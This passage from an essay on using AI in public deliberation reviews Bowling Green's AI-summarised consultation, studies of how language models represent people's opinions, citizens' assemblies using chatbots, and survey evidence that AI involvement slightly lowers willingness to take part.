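Popular ideas did better, though not equally. Redeveloping the riverfront had more than 80 per cent positive feedback, according to the county's leader, Doug Gorman, in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, and the plan includes a commitment to invest in it. In a separate analysis, the BG2050 Initiative (2026) calls walkability one of the clearest priorities in the data, with overwhelming support for more sidewalks. The short descriptions of the nine priorities do not mention sidewalks, although the one on land use could cover them.

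That analysis also returns to grouping voters, rating ideas by how evenly support or opposition is spread among clusters of them and labeling each idea as widely liked, widely disliked or polarized. County planners intend to use it when they revise the official development plan. According to the analysis, residents reacted badly to the suggestion that Bowling Green should market itself as an "AI capital".

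### Who took part, and who checked the summary

Lukensmeyer writes that roughly 10 per cent of the community took part and that the participants closely mirrored its population. That figure is about right for the city, but the organisers had invited residents of the county, where the share was closer to 5 per cent. The consultation's data cannot confirm that participants were representative, because the organisers stored no demographic information. They did work hard to reach people, handing out material in several languages and visiting churches and mosques.

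Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards and reports in *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* that 90 per cent of them said they understood the community's wishes better, and that they estimated an average saving of 28 days' work. These are the developer's own figures. A leader who has read only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out, and the participants whose opinions are missing are best placed to notice.

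*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had the models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion, then rated a summary for how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of it as a basis for policy. The topic and the number of opinions both affected how well the models did. A town could check its own summaries this way by sending a draft to a random sample of participants and asking whether they can find their own view in it.

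Micah Weinberg makes a similar recommendation in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Weinberg also wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human summaries do, and would bar tools that fail. This comparison is fair because tired analysts also miss things, and Bowling Green's volunteers condensed the ideas at least as much as the software had.

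### AI in citizens' assemblies

There is still little evidence on AI in real mini-publics. In late 2024 an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, used AI to transcribe its discussions and help facilitators make sense of them. The organisers had invited 12,500 residents by letter and selected 30. Over two weekends the members agreed on 23 recommendations, each with more than 77 per cent support. Assemblies without AI often reach similar agreement, so this result is only weak evidence about the software's effect.

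*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment that could provide further evidence. In spring 2026, about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers randomly varied whether students used AI to learn about the issue and whether AI helped to combine their viewpoints. The four resulting conditions allow them to test whether AI helps with one task but harms the other. The conference abstract describes measures of knowledge, attitudes and trust but gives no results.

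With about 200 students on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If members of the same group influenced each other, it could reliably detect only larger effects. Students discussing AI at their own universities may know more about the technology and feel more strongly about it than members of an ordinary citizens' assembly.

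Emilia Blank's *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (2026), presented at the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) conference in September, is a study of a real assembly in a medium-sized German municipality. The assembly discussed how to encourage democratic participation, and its members could question a chatbot that drew on the information experts had given them. Blank observed the meetings, interviewed members and surveyed them before, during and after the process, but the published abstract does not report the findings. Because members chose how much to use the chatbot, the interviews may be more informative than a comparison of heavy and light users. They could show, for example, whether people asked the chatbot questions they would otherwise have put to an expert or to one another.

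### Whether people would join

Everyone in these studies had already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked how AI affects people's willingness to join. They surveyed 1,850 Germans, with quotas to match the adult population for age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in a public deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers drew these at random from a list of twelve and randomly attributed half to AI and half to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in such a deliberation and answered five questions about its likely quality.

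Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations) lower. AI therefore put people off somewhat but did not make most of them refuse. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, the "sense-making" tasks that the OECD found to be among the most common uses. Respondents minded AI much less as a fact-checker, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought it less suited to that job.

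The gap was wider among people who saw AI as risky, and narrower among those who expected it to benefit society or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. By the study's estimates, someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three counts would be slightly more interested in the AI version. Attitudes to technology in general did not affect the gap.

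Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" because it does not match familiar divisions such as education. This makes it harder to correct, since organisers of citizens' assemblies usually balance members by age, gender and education. An assembly could match the population on all three and still include too few people who distrust AI. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they select members, as some climate assemblies have asked about concern over climate change.

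### Whether reluctance predicts behaviour

Respondents said whether a session interested them and whether they would go, but they did not have to attend one. Income, having young children and past political activity had no clear effect on their answers, and people in full-time work were slightly more interested than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that a lack of time or money might matter more once people have to give up an evening. The survey may therefore measure attitudes better than it predicts attendance. Each respondent also saw both AI and human versions, which may have drawn attention to a difference that an ordinary invitation would hardly mention.

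People often like AI assistance once they have tried it, but a good experience cannot persuade those who decline to take part. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups dividing money among charities preferred having an AI facilitator to having none. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that the German respondents never saw any AI output. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply to this kind of objection that people deciding whether to accept an invitation have usually not seen any either.

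Nearly 8,000 people took part in Bowling Green even though AI analysed the results. This shows that AI need not keep people away, but it is unclear how many more would have taken part without it, or how many participants knew about it. An assembly that sends out thousands of letters could test the effect cheaply by mentioning the AI in a random half of them and counting the replies. If 4 per cent of people normally replied, a mailing the size of the one in Deschutes County would usually be enough to detect a fall to 3 per cent. The organisers could then check whether the people put off were those who distrust AI.

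### The case for scale and its critics

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks AI could ease the conflict Fishkin described between deliberation and mass participation. If software can moderate, translate and summarise, thousands of small groups could discuss the same question and learn what the other groups said. Enríquez and colleagues add that each extra participant costs little once such a system exists.

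AI might also help people who find official language difficult. Sharoff describes a European project, iDem, which found that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Sharoff also suggests that models could turn personal stories into structured arguments that institutions will take seriously. Young and Sanders would probably have welcomed the simpler documents but objected to the rewritten stories, because they wanted institutions to learn to listen to testimony as people give it.

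Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such tools depoliticise participation. Oleart had earlier made a similar complaint about the European Union's citizens' panels, which invite people as individuals and leave out the parties, unions and movements that usually turn grievances into demands. The objection applies well to Polis, where a statement can win 90 per cent support without anyone being responsible for pressing it on the government, and where agreement on a list of popular measures doesn't settle who should pay for them. Critics call it technosolutionism when governments expect software to fix problems that come from unequal power or a lack of political will. The OECD explicitly rejects that approach, and Weinberg, who favours using AI, writes that the remaining obstacles are "political and bureaucratic". Most public bodies lack staff who can audit the tools, and a few private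 companies control much of the technology.

DemocracyNext, a think tank that promotes citizens' assemblies and helped to organise the one in Deschutes County, has warned that AI could weaken citizens' own capacities. The experiments in which people learned less when AI did the work for them give this worry some support. In most consultations, however, AI replaces reading by officials rather than reasoning by citizens, so the officials may be the ones who learn less. A planner who spends 28 days reading residents' comments might learn things about the town that a summary would leave out. The risk to citizens is greater where AI explains the issue or drafts the group's conclusions, the two uses that the Finnish experiment compares.

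Landemore's supporters can reply that, for most people, the alternative to a discussion with AI is no discussion. This is a strong argument for using AI to include people an assembly would leave out, but a weaker one for using it in a meeting of 30 people who could talk and take notes without it.

Weinberg reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a contested land-use question, but the city left deliberation to residents. When it had to decide what to do with the site of a demolished stadium, it drew an assembly of 20 residents by lot, who discussed the matter face to face for 30 hours. They recommended a mixture of recreation, nature restoration and cultural spaces. A group that wanted a single use for the land collected enough signatures to force a public vote on its own plan, and the council added the assembly's plan to the ballot.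 According to Lukensmeyer, voters backed the assembly. The campaign had the political contest that Oleart calls for, and it gave opponents a public chance to defeat the recommendation. Participants in a Polis consultation have no such chance when they disagree with the summary.
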